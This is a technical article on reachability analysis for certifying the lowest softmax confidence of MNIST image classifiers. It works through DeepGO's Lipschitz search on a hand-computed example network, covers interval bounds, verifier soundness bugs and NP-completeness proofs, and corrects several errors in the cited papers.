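# Reachability analysis for certifying the confidence of MNIST image classifiers

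## What is certified: the lowest confidence over a set of images

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes which outputs the network can produce from a set of inputs. The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, where it is used to compute every state a system can reach from a range of starting conditions. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to image classifiers. The input set is then a collection of images, and the reachable set contains every output they can produce. If the reachable set spans several classes, the classifier may be unsafe on that collection.

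The output being analysed is the confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 0 with 99 percent confidence, and an analyst wants to know how far that confidence can fall if a few pixels can take any shade of grey. A proof that it stays above, say, 70 percent for every combination of shades certifies the classification for all of those images, including those that are never tested. The network computes this confidence itself, and it may not match how often the network is right.

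### From pixels to confidence

MNIST, a database of handwritten digits, is a standard benchmark for such analyses. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses an MNIST classifier with one input image as its example of a verification task. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for the background to 255 for full ink. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so an image becomes a list of 784 numbers in that range.

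A convolutional network transforms this list layer by layer. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias; the stride is the number of pixels from one position to the next. The ReLU operation then replaces every negative result by zero and leaves the others alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. Pooling shrinks the result by keeping only the average or the maximum of each small patch. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ into ten positive probabilities that add up to 1:

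$$c_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_{10}}}.$$

Convolution and average pooling are linear, which makes them easy to analyse. ReLU and maximum pooling are piecewise linear, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, meaning that they apply different linear functions in different regions of the input. Maximum pooling can be written in terms of ReLU using the identity $\max(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+y$, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use to encode it in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, so ReLU is the main difficulty before the softmax. When the input to a ReLU unit can be negative for some images and positive for others, an exact analysis has to split the set of images in two and follow both parts, and a network with many such units can require many splits. Softmax is smooth and curved,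 so methods built for piecewise linear functions need an additional technique to handle it.

### A box of images and its reachable interval

The analyst first chooses a lower limit $a_i$ and an upper limit $b_i$ for every pixel $i$. The input subspace contains every image whose pixels all stay within these limits. A pixel that should not change gets two equal limits, so the subspace is a box with one dimension for each pixel that can vary.

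*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), which introduced the tool DeepGO, lets eight pixels of a digit take any value from 0 to 1 and holds the rest fixed. Most robustness benchmarks use a different box, in which every pixel may vary, but only within a small radius of its original value. A certificate for one box gives no assurance about the other.

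Checking every image is infeasible even for a small box. Eight free pixels with 256 grey levels each give $256^8$ images, about $1.8\times10^{19}$. The box also contains every shade between those levels, so a certificate for the box covers every image in it that an ordinary file can store. However, the lowest confidence in the box may occur at an image with shades that no such file can store.

Write $c(x)$ for the confidence that the network assigns to the class under study when it receives image $x$. The reachable interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of $c$ over the box $X$:

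$$\left[\inf_{x\in X}c(x),\ \sup_{x\in X}c(x)\right].$$

Both ends belong to actual images, because $c$ is continuous and the box is closed and bounded. Every value in between belongs to some image as well. To see why, take an image with the lowest confidence and one with the highest, and blend the first gradually into the second along a straight line. A box contains the whole line between any two of its points, so every blend is an admissible image. Along the line the confidence changes without jumps, and a quantity that moves from 0.73 to 0.95 without jumps must pass through 0.80 on the way. The interval therefore has no gaps, and its two ends describe the possible confidences completely. Ruan and colleagues rely on the same fact when they report only a lower and an upper bound. (The predicted class, by contrast, does jump, so the argument works for the confidence and the logits only.)

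A certificate needs only a lower bound on the confidence over the box, not the exact minimum. A certified lower bound is a number $L$ proven to satisfy $L\le c(x)$ for every image $x$ in the box. If $L$ is at least the threshold, the analysis has certified the classification at that threshold. If $L$ is smaller, the result is inconclusive, because the true lowest confidence may still be above the threshold.

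### An example network with one free pixel

The following example network is small enough to work out with pencil and paper. Its input is an image of three by three pixels, and it has a single filter with stride 1 and no bias:

$$\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&p&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre pixel $p$, originally 0, can take any value in $[0,1]$, and the other eight pixels stay fixed. At $p=0$ the image shows two dark dots, one above the other. As $p$ grows, the gap between them fills until they form a vertical stroke.

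The filter fits into the image in four positions. In the upper left it covers the pixels 0, 1 in the first row and 0, $p$ in the second, which gives $1\cdot0-1\cdot1-2\cdot0+2\cdot p=2p-1$. The other positions work the same way, so the four units before ReLU are

- upper left: $2p-1$
- upper right: $1-2p$
- lower left: $2-p$
- lower right: $p-2$

The lower-left unit lies between 1 and 2 whatever $p$ is, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The lower-right unit lies between $-2$ and $-1$, so ReLU always sets it to zero. Both upper units range from $-1$ to 1 and change sign at $p=0.5$. Tjeng and colleagues call such units unstable, and exact analysis of large networks takes so much computation because of them.

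The network has two classes. Logit A is twice the lower-left unit after ReLU, which is $4-2p$. Logit B is the sum of the two upper units after ReLU. One of these is always the negative of the other before ReLU, so only one can survive, and the sum is $1-2p$ for $p\le0.5$ and $2p-1$ above. The margin of A, its logit minus that of B, follows by subtraction:

$$m(p)=\begin{cases}(4-2p)-(1-2p)=3 & \text{for } p\le 0.5,\\ (4-2p)-(2p-1)=5-4p & \text{for } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

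With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the margin, a simplification that *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also uses. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{z_A}$ gives

$$c_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

| p | logit A | logit B | margin | confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
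| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

The margin stays at 3 over the first half of the range and then falls steadily to 1. Its exact range is $[1,3]$. Since the sigmoid rises with the margin, the confidence has its extremes in the same places, and its exact range is $[0.731, 0.953]$. (The unrounded ends are 0.73106 and 0.95257, so the rounding has moved both outwards, as it should in a guarantee.)

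A threshold of 0.7 therefore holds for every value of $p$. A threshold of 0.75 fails because it requires a margin of at least $\ln 3\approx1.099$, and the margin drops below that once $p$ exceeds about 0.975. Only the seven darkest of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file violate the 0.75 threshold.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Running one image from the box through the network gives the confidence for that image, and the lowest confidence over the box can be no higher. Testing therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest confidence. A certificate needs a lower bound, which no number of tests can give without further knowledge about the network, such as the limit DeepGO uses on how fast the network's output can change.

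An adversarial attack searches the box for an image that the network gets wrong, typically by following the slope of the output downhill. If it finds one, that image proves the network can fail within the box, and anyone can check this by running the network on it. Ruan and colleagues observe that such methods can find adversarial examples efficiently but cannot prove that none exist when the search finds nothing.

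The example network shows how easily that happens. An attacker who starts at the original image, $p=0$, and looks for a direction in which the confidence falls will find none, because the margin stays at 3 all the way to $p=0.5$. Random guessing does not do much better against the threshold of 0.75, since twenty values of $p$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ all miss the strip above 0.975 with a probability of about 61 percent. With one pixel an analyst can try every grey level, but with eight free pixels there are far too many combinations to try, and a strip like this one can be missed.

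Real networks behave the same way. For one MNIST classifier whose pixels could each change by up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Across the networks they examined, their exact method also found adversarial examples for more images than a strong gradient-based attack did. Anyone relying on the attack alone would have counted those additional images as robust.

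Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such cases on purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks on synthetic data, each with ten planted counterexamples, which are inputs inside the permitted box that the network misclassifies although it classifies the surroundings correctly. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a standard slope-following attack, from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, with box radii of 0.2 and 0.5, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from the point where the network's answer becomes correct again. These networks are artificial, and nothing suggests that ordinary MNIST classifiers have hidden failures at a similar rate. But even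 one missed counterexample shows that a network may still have failures when strong attacks find none.

### Confidence above a threshold and a kept class

Most of the literature on robustness certifies that the correct class stays ahead of all the others on every image in the box, rather than certifying a confidence threshold. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition using the smallest margin of the correct class over any competitor on each image. The network is robust exactly when that margin stays above zero throughout the box. Softmax doesn't affect this condition because it preserves the order of the logits, so a verifier that checks only the class can stop before the softmax layer.

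Requiring a confidence above 0.5 is stricter than requiring only the correct label, because a class with more than half of the probability must rank above every other class. Ruan and colleagues apply this reasoning to an image of a 0, for which their tool computed a lower bound of 74.36 percent on the confidence. That leaves at most 25.64 percent for the other nine digits combined, so the classification remains 0.

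The reverse inference fails when there are more than two classes. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.1, so the winning class has a probability of at least 0.1, but keeping the class guarantees nothing more. A network that gives the correct digit 0.19 and each of the others 0.09 has kept the class and would pass the usual robustness check, but anyone who required 70 percent confidence would reject the answer.

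A certificate at a threshold of 0.5 or less does not establish that the class is kept. At a threshold of 0.4, for example, a digit can have a confidence of 0.45 while another digit has 0.55. In the example network, which has only two classes, a confidence above 0.5, a positive margin and a kept class are equivalent, so intuitions from it may not carry over to MNIST.

Some verification papers state properties in terms of probability. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), for instance, uses the condition that the softmax output for a class is at least some value δ. Such properties are much rarer than kept-class properties, presumably because verifying them requires putting the softmax layer back into the calculation.

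### Sound and complete methods

For a given network, box and threshold, the property "the confidence never falls below the threshold" is either true or false. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a verification method can return one of three verdicts on it: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A method is sound if the property is true whenever the verdict is "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

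A certification method must be sound, because a certificate from an unsound method proves no more than a failed attack. Whether to require completeness as well depends on the computing time available. Deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, so the running time of every known exact algorithm can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Tjeng and colleagues add that a complete method with a time limit also leaves some cases undecided, although allowing more time can settle more of them.

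The usual way to save computation is to find an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable output and possibly some that no image produces. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) seeks an accurate but efficient outer approximation because the exact reachable set takes too much computation. If the over-approximation satisfies the property, the exact set does too, so the method is sound. If the over-approximation violates the property, the exact set may still satisfy it, because the violating outputs may be ones that no image produces. In the terms of *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), an over-approximated reachable set is sound but incomplete.

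Interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation of the methods of this kind, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit and ignores how the units depend on one another. In the example network, each of the two upper units ranges from 0 to 1 after ReLU. Adding these ranges as if the units were independent gives logit B a range of $[0,2]$. Its true range is $[0,1]$, because whenever one unit is positive the other is zero. Logit A never falls below 2, so the method can guarantee a margin of only $2-2=0$, and hence a confidence of only 0.5.

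That bound is correct but too loose to be of much use. It leaves undecided both the threshold of 0.7, which holds, and the threshold of 0.75, which fails. Only an actual image, such as the one with $p=1$, can prove that failure. Much of the work on verification since then has gone into tightening such bounds with less computation than an exact answer requires.

A soundness proof applies to a method as described, but the program that implements it may deviate from that description. Zhou and colleagues tested several leading verifiers on their planted counterexamples. On one network with average pooling, a version of α,β-CROWN, the tool that later won the 2026 competition, wrongly reported as safe all nine instances that contained a known counterexample. The error came from a software library that treated pooling windows, without warning, as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers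 have since fixed it. Troxell and colleagues instead built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand, and also found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

Errors of this sort are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most benchmark cases in advance. In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If no tool finds such an input, a wrong certificate can go unpenalized.

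Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. If the threshold for the example network were exactly $1/(1+e^{-1})$, its true lowest confidence, the certificate would hold in exact arithmetic, but rounding could put the computed confidence on either side of the threshold. Ladner and colleagues handle borderline cases by running every submitted counterexample again in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample misses the required output by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

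## DeepGO's method: searching for the lowest confidence with a Lipschitz constant

DeepGO searches for the lowest confidence over a box of images by running the network on selected images from that box. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the confidence can change when the image changes by a given amount, so the results also give a lower bound on the confidence between tested images. With enough tests, these bounds can prove that the confidence never falls below the threshold anywhere in the box.

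Ruan and colleagues took up two existing problems, safety verification and output range analysis. Safety verification means determining whether the predicted class changes for any image in a box. Huang and Kwiatkowska, who wrote the DeepGO paper with Ruan, had already worked on this problem with a method that divides the space of inputs or hidden-layer values into discrete steps and searches through them. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about those steps. For output range analysis, Dutta, Jha and colleagues had built a tool called SHERLOCK, described in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It computes guaranteed limits for the outputs of a network with ReLU units, but leaves out the softmax layer.

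DeepGO covers both with a single formulation. The analyst chooses a function $o$ of the network's outputs, and the tool searches for the lowest and highest value of $o$ over the box. Any function with a Lipschitz constant will do:

- For the output range of a class, $o$ returns the confidence in that class. It can also return a logit.
- For safety, $o$ returns the largest amount by which the confidence in any class exceeds the confidence in the original one. The network keeps the class throughout the box if this amount never rises above zero. With a tolerance of ε the decision has an error of up to 2ε, so very close cases stay open.
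- For comparing robustness, the analyst subtracts the lowest confidence from the highest. Ruan and colleagues call the difference the reachability diameter, and count the network with the smaller diameter as the more robust one. They compare two boxes on the same network in the same way.

The diameter measures how much the confidence varies, not its lowest value, which is all that matters for a certificate. By this measure, a network whose confidence stays between 0.30 and 0.31 would count as more robust than one whose confidence stays between 0.90 and 1.

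### A Lipschitz constant from the layers

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a constant $K$ for the whole network, because a change in the image passes through the layers one after another. For a convolutional or fully connected layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant is the operator norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two values, so it contributes a factor of 1. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that these layers and max pooling have Lipschitz constants. Ruan and colleagues extend this result to the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1, and to the sigmoid and softmax.

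Ruan and colleagues' formulas for the sigmoid and softmax contain mistakes. The slope of the sigmoid $s$ is $s(1-s)$, which has a maximum of 1/4 at $s=0.5$, so a layer with sigmoid activation has the constant $\frac14\|W\|$. The long version of the paper gives $\frac12\|W\|$ in both the theorem and the proof, while the conference version uses 1/2 in the theorem and 1/4 in the proof. This mistake is harmless because a constant that is too large is still valid and only makes the search slower.

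The softmax slip can do more damage. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $z_i$ the logit of class $i$, the correct derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_j}=p_j(1-p_j),\qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=-p_i\,p_j\quad(i\neq j).$$

None of the softmax's partial derivatives exceeds 1/4 in size. Ruan and colleagues use the softmax layer's inputs, the logits, where the output probabilities belong, which gives a constant of $\sup(|z_i|+|z_iz_j|)$. In the example network, where logit A can reach 4, this is $4+16=20$, far more than necessary. When the logits are small, the formula can underestimate the slope. If two classes have logits within 0.1 of zero, it gives at most 0.11, but the true slope is about 0.25. A value of $K$ based on 0.11 could be too small, and the search could then certify something false.

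Even with correct formulas, multiplying layer constants tends to give a large $K$. In the example network, the four units before ReLU change by 2, −2, −1 and 1 for each unit of $p$, so the vector of all four changes at a rate of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The margin weights the units by −1, −1, 2 and 0, which gives a norm of $\sqrt6\approx2.45$, and the sigmoid contributes a factor of 1/4. The product is about 1.94, but the confidence's steepest slope is only about 0.786, at $p=1$. The product is larger because it assumes that the input to each layer changes in the direction that the layer amplifies most. These overestimates multiply with depth. If the constant for each of ten layers is twice as large as necessary, $K$ is 1,024 times too large.

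The method requires a known limit $K$ on the slope, because otherwise the confidence could dip sharply between two tested images. In practice, Ruan and colleagues estimate $K$ during the search from the slopes seen so far, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. The following calculations assume a valid $K$.

### The search along one pixel

For a single free pixel, DeepGO uses the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm from 1972. If the network's confidence is $c(s)$ at pixel value $s$, then its confidence at any other value $p$ is at least $c(s)-K|p-s|$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. On a graph, this lower bound is a tent whose peak touches the confidence curve at $s$ and whose sides fall with slope $K$.

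Each evaluation gives one tent. Taking the highest tent at each $p$ produces a sawtooth line, and the whole confidence curve lies on or above it. The lowest point of that line is therefore a certified lower bound, $l$, on the minimum confidence. The lowest confidence found so far, $u$, is an upper bound on the minimum because an actual image attains it. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) studies the equivalent construction for finding a maximum and notes that no better bound is possible from the same evaluations and the same $K$.

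Between two neighbouring points $s<t$, the tents meet at the pixel value $p^*$ and the height $z$:

$$p^*=\frac{s+t}{2}+\frac{c(s)-c(t)}{2K},\qquad z=\frac{c(s)+c(t)}{2}-\frac{K(t-s)}{2}.$$

The search begins by evaluating both ends of the pixel's range and then repeats four steps:

1. Find the deepest notch of the sawtooth, with its bottom at $p^*$ and height $z$.
2. Run the network at $p^*$ to obtain $c(p^*)$.
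3. Replace the notch by the two smaller ones on either side of the new tent.
4. Update $l$ and $u$, and stop if $u-l\le\varepsilon$.

Ruan and colleagues give a separate formula for each of the two new minima, but the results are always equal. The left tent falls from $c(s)$ to $z$ on the way from $s$ to $p^*$, so $K(p^*-s)=c(s)-z$. Putting this into the formula for the height of the new left notch gives

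$$\frac{c(s)+c(p^*)}{2}-\frac{c(s)-z}{2}=\frac{c(p^*)+z}{2},$$

and the right notch gives the same. Both new bottoms lie halfway between the old bottom and the newly found confidence.

The search next evaluates the point where the lower bound on the confidence is lowest, even if the confidence there turns out to be high. It therefore cannot get stuck on a plateau the way a gradient-based attack can.

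### Five evaluations on the example network

In the example network, $K=0.8$ is a valid constant and only slightly above the steepest slope. The search first evaluates $p=0$ and $p=1$, where the confidence is 0.953 and 0.731. The tents from these two points meet at a height of

$$\frac{0.953+0.731}{2}-\frac{0.8\cdot1}{2}\approx0.442.$$

After two evaluations, the lower bound is 0.442, well below the true minimum of 0.731. The Lipschitz bounds from the two points meet at $p\approx0.5+0.2215/1.6\approx0.638$, where the method evaluates next. The margin there is $5-4\cdot0.638\approx2.45$ and the confidence is 0.920. On each side of this point, the new lower bound has its minimum at $(0.920+0.442)/2\approx0.681$.

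Three evaluations therefore certify a threshold of 0.65 for every shade of the pixel, including all those the search never tried. They do not certify 0.70, although that threshold holds too. Two further evaluations settle it:

| evaluations so far | newest point | confidence there | lower bound $l$ | lowest confidence found $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.442 | 0.731 |
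| 3 | 0.638 | 0.920 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.953 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.731 |

The fourth evaluation does not change the lower bound, because it removes only one of two equally deep notches. The fifth removes the other.

With the layer-by-layer constant of 1.94 in place of 0.8, the first lower bound is about −0.13, which is uninformative because confidence cannot be negative. The third evaluation raises the bound to 0.407, and certifying 0.70 takes eleven evaluations instead of five. In one dimension, the extra evaluations are a minor drawback of using a constant computed directly from the weights.

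### Why the search comes to an end

Ruan and colleagues prove convergence in two steps. They first argue that the lower bounds rise strictly with each iteration and never exceed the minimum, and conclude that the bounds approach it. They then argue that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole range, so the lowest value found also approaches the minimum.

Neither step holds as written. The bound does not rise at every iteration, as the fourth evaluation in the table shows, and even if it did, it could level off before reaching the minimum. The search also need not fill the whole range, because it skips regions whose notches lie above the rest.

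The conclusion is still correct, and a short argument can replace the proof. As long as the search continues, $u-l>\varepsilon$. The deepest notch has height $l$, and the confidence at its neighbouring points is at least $u$. A tent with slope $K$ falls that far only over a distance of more than $\varepsilon/K$, so each new point lies more than $\varepsilon/K$ away from every earlier one. Fewer than $K/\varepsilon+1$ such points fit into the range from 0 to 1. For $K=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the search needs at most 16 evaluations, and it needs five for the example network.

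The number of evaluations a search actually needs depends on the shape of the curve around its lowest point. If the curve drops to the minimum along a straight slope, the number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, according to Bouttier and colleagues. A flat bottom takes many more, because a slightly lower value could lie anywhere along it. In the example network, the minimum lies at the end of a slope, and seven evaluations bring $l$ and $u$ within 0.0001 of each other. The maximum of 0.953, however, extends over the whole plateau from $p=0$ to $p=0.5$. To prove within 0.001 that no shade on the plateau exceeds it, the evaluations can be at most $2\varepsilon/K=0.0025$ apart, so the search needs about 200 of them. An analyst who wants only a certificate doesn't need these evaluations.

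### Several free pixels

With more than one free pixel, the tents become cones in a space of many dimensions. Finding the lowest point between many cones is a hard problem in its own right. Bouttier and colleagues relate it to the computation of Voronoi diagrams, for which the effort grows exponentially with the dimension. Ruan and colleagues avoid the cones by nesting one-dimensional searches inside one another:

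$$\min_{x\in X}c(x)=\min_{x_1}\Big(\min_{x_2}\big(\cdots\min_{x_n}c(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)\Big).$$

With two free pixels, the outer search varies the first one. For each shade it tries, an inner search keeps that shade fixed, varies the second pixel and returns the lowest confidence it finds. The outer search uses this value as the height of its curve at that shade and draws its next tent from it. This works because the same Lipschitz constant $K$ applies to the curve of inner minima. If the first pixel changes by $d$, the confidence for each shade of the second pixel changes by at most $Kd$, so the lowest confidence also changes by at most $Kd$.

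Each search stops once its best value is within a tolerance ε of its lower bound. The innermost search therefore returns a confidence that some image attains, but that may be up to ε above the true minimum. The next level builds its tents on these values, so its lower bound can also be up to ε too high. Its best value can be another ε above that bound, so the number it returns can be up to 2ε too high. Each further level adds up to one more ε. With eight free pixels and the same tolerance at every level, the final number may exceed the true minimum by up to 8ε, or 0.4 if ε is 0.05.

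The error bound grows only linearly with the number of levels, as Ruan and colleagues point out. But a certificate depends on the total error, and keeping that at 0.05 over eight levels would require a tolerance of about 0.006 at each level. Bouttier and colleagues prove that the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm still works with inexact evaluations if their error has a known limit that is not much larger than the target precision. The nested scheme is therefore workable in principle, as long as the analyst keeps track of the errors.

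The inner search could keep the certificate valid by returning its lower bound $l$ instead of the lowest confidence it has found. All tents at the next level would then start at or below the true curve, so the outermost lower bound would hold without any deduction for the tolerance, though it might be loose.

The running time is harder to control than the error. If each search takes ten points, a plain nested search requires 100 runs of the network for two free pixels and $10^8$ for eight. At a thousand runs per second, computing one end of the interval for eight pixels takes more than a day. Letting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary is infeasible. DeepGO's successor, DeepAgn, uses the same nested scheme. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DeepAgn, reports that the evaluation time grows exponentially with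 the number of pixels.

Ruan and colleagues propose an adaptive variant that keeps all the inner searches open and always continues the one that a numerical measure ranks highest, instead of finishing each inner search before returning to the outer one. This avoids evaluating shades of the first pixel that cannot contain the minimum, but it does not remove the exponential growth in general. For a function of $d$ variables, the worst-case error after $n$ evaluations shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. With eight pixels, halving the error can thus take $2^8=256$ times as many evaluations. Bouttier and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm is optimal in this worst-case sense.

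DeepGO only has to run the network, so the number of layers and units does not directly affect the search. Ruan and colleagues conclude that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network. But a larger network takes longer to run, and a Lipschitz constant computed from its layers usually grows with every layer.

### Which errors the definition permits

Whether a computed interval amounts to a certificate depends on the side on which it may be wrong. In the long version of their paper, Ruan and colleagues accept an interval $[l,u]$ as the solution, for a tolerance of ε, if

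$$l\ge\inf_{x\in X}c(x)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\le\sup_{x\in X}c(x)+\varepsilon.$$

The first condition prevents $l$ from being too low, but a certificate needs assurance that $l$ is not too high. For the example network with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the interval $[0.9,0.9]$ satisfies the definition, since 0.9 is above 0.681 and below 1.003. Yet the confidence falls to 0.731 at $p=1$, so 0.9 is not a guaranteed minimum.

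In the conference version, from the same year, Ruan and colleagues correct this by requiring $l$ and $u$ to lie within ε of the true minimum and maximum, respectively, in either direction. Zhang and colleagues use the same definition for DeepAgn. Because $l$ can exceed the minimum by up to ε, the certified lower bound is $l-\varepsilon$. Certifying a threshold of 0.70 with a tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires $l$ to be at least 0.75. The example network could not pass this test even if $l$ were exactly right, because $0.731-0.05=0.681$, which is below 0.70.

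Dutta and colleagues had already defined SHERLOCK's output interval so that no deduction is needed. The interval must contain every output the network can produce from the input set, so its lower end is itself a certified lower bound. It may extend beyond the true range by at most the tolerance at either end.

The one-dimensional search in DeepGO could meet this stricter definition, since the lowest point of the sawtooth is never above the true minimum. However, as Ruan and colleagues describe the algorithm, it returns the network's output at a point instead of the height of the sawtooth. That output is only an upper bound on the minimum, so only the sawtooth's lowest value is safe to certify, although the two differ by at most ε when the search stops.

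### The proof of NP-completeness

Ruan and colleagues also try to prove that their reachability problem is NP-complete, but both parts of the proof need repair. One part must show that the problem is in NP, which means that a computer could solve it quickly if it were allowed to guess correctly along the way. The other must show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

In the argument for membership in NP, the computer guesses which pixels have to change, and in which order, and then optimises them one by one. This can miss the minimum if two pixels have to change together. One example is the function $|x_1-x_2|-\frac12(x_1+x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute, with both pixels starting at 0. Raising either pixel alone makes the function larger, so optimising them one at a time, in either order, leaves both at 0. The minimum is −1, with both pixels at 1.

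The hardness part translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all clauses at once. Ruan and colleagues represent each variable by an input, with positive values for true and negative ones for false. The network they construct works as follows:

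1. For each variable $v$, one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. The first is positive if the variable is true, the second if it is false.
2. For each clause, a unit adds up the three units that match its terms. The sum is positive if at least one term is true, and zero if none is.
3. The output layer reverses the sign of every clause unit, and $o$ returns the largest of the results.

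The final value $w$ is therefore negative if the input satisfies every clause and zero if any clause fails.

Ruan and colleagues then state that the formula is satisfiable exactly when $w$ cannot reach 0. This is wrong, because an input of all zeros makes every unit zero and so always produces $w=0$. The claim still fails if the inputs are restricted to 1 and −1, as in their proof. For example, the formula "A or B or C" is satisfiable, but setting all three variables to false gives $w=0$. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it, but they gave the condition for every assignment to satisfy it.

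The construction works if we ask whether the minimum of $w$ is below 0. If an assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the matching input of ones and minus ones makes every clause unit at least 1, so the minimum is −1 or lower. If no assignment does, $w$ is zero everywhere. Because the two cases differ by at least 1, computing the minimum with a tolerance slightly below 0.5 would solve 3-SAT. Approximating the minimum to that tolerance is therefore NP-hard too.

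Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, see no reason to doubt that reachability is NP-complete, but find flaws in this proof and in an earlier one by Katz and colleagues. They object to a different step in Ruan and colleagues' proof, which replaces every input by its sign. They point out that the signs of the parts do not determine the sign of a sum. For example, 2 − 3 is negative and 2 − 1 is positive. This objection seems to matter little for the construction above, which only adds numbers that are zero or positive. The replacement does fail for an input of exactly 0, which becomes 1, but the corrected question about the minimum does not need the replacement.

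For networks with piecewise linear units, Sälzer and Lange give a sound proof. They guess, for each ReLU unit, whether it passes its input on or returns zero. Once these choices are fixed, the network is linear, and the remaining question is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Their proof applies to logits and margins, but not directly to probabilities after softmax.

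Ruan and colleagues stress that the difficulty of DeepGO's method depends on the number of inputs that may change, not on the number of hidden units, which is usually far larger. But Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise linear units stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs vary. DeepGO is therefore attractive when only a few pixels may change in a large network, while methods that split cases by ReLU unit are attractive when many pixels may change but few units are unstable.

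### Timings against SHERLOCK and Reluplex

Ruan and colleagues compare DeepGO's speed with that of two tools for ReLU networks, SHERLOCK and Reluplex. SHERLOCK follows the slope to a local extreme, then uses a solver to check whether any input produces an output beyond that extreme by more than the tolerance. If so, the search continues from that input. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the range is complete. The solver works on a mixed integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here one 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU unit. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, handles only yes-or-no questions about a network, so Dutta and colleagues ran it repeatedly with narrower ranges each time to obtain an interval.

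The six test networks compute functions with two inputs and one output:

| network | hidden layers × units per layer | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-0 | 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| N-1 | 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| N-2 | 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| N-3 | 1 × 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| N-4 | 1 × 1,000 | 7 min 57.8 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
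| N-5 | 6 × 250 | 9 min 48.4 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

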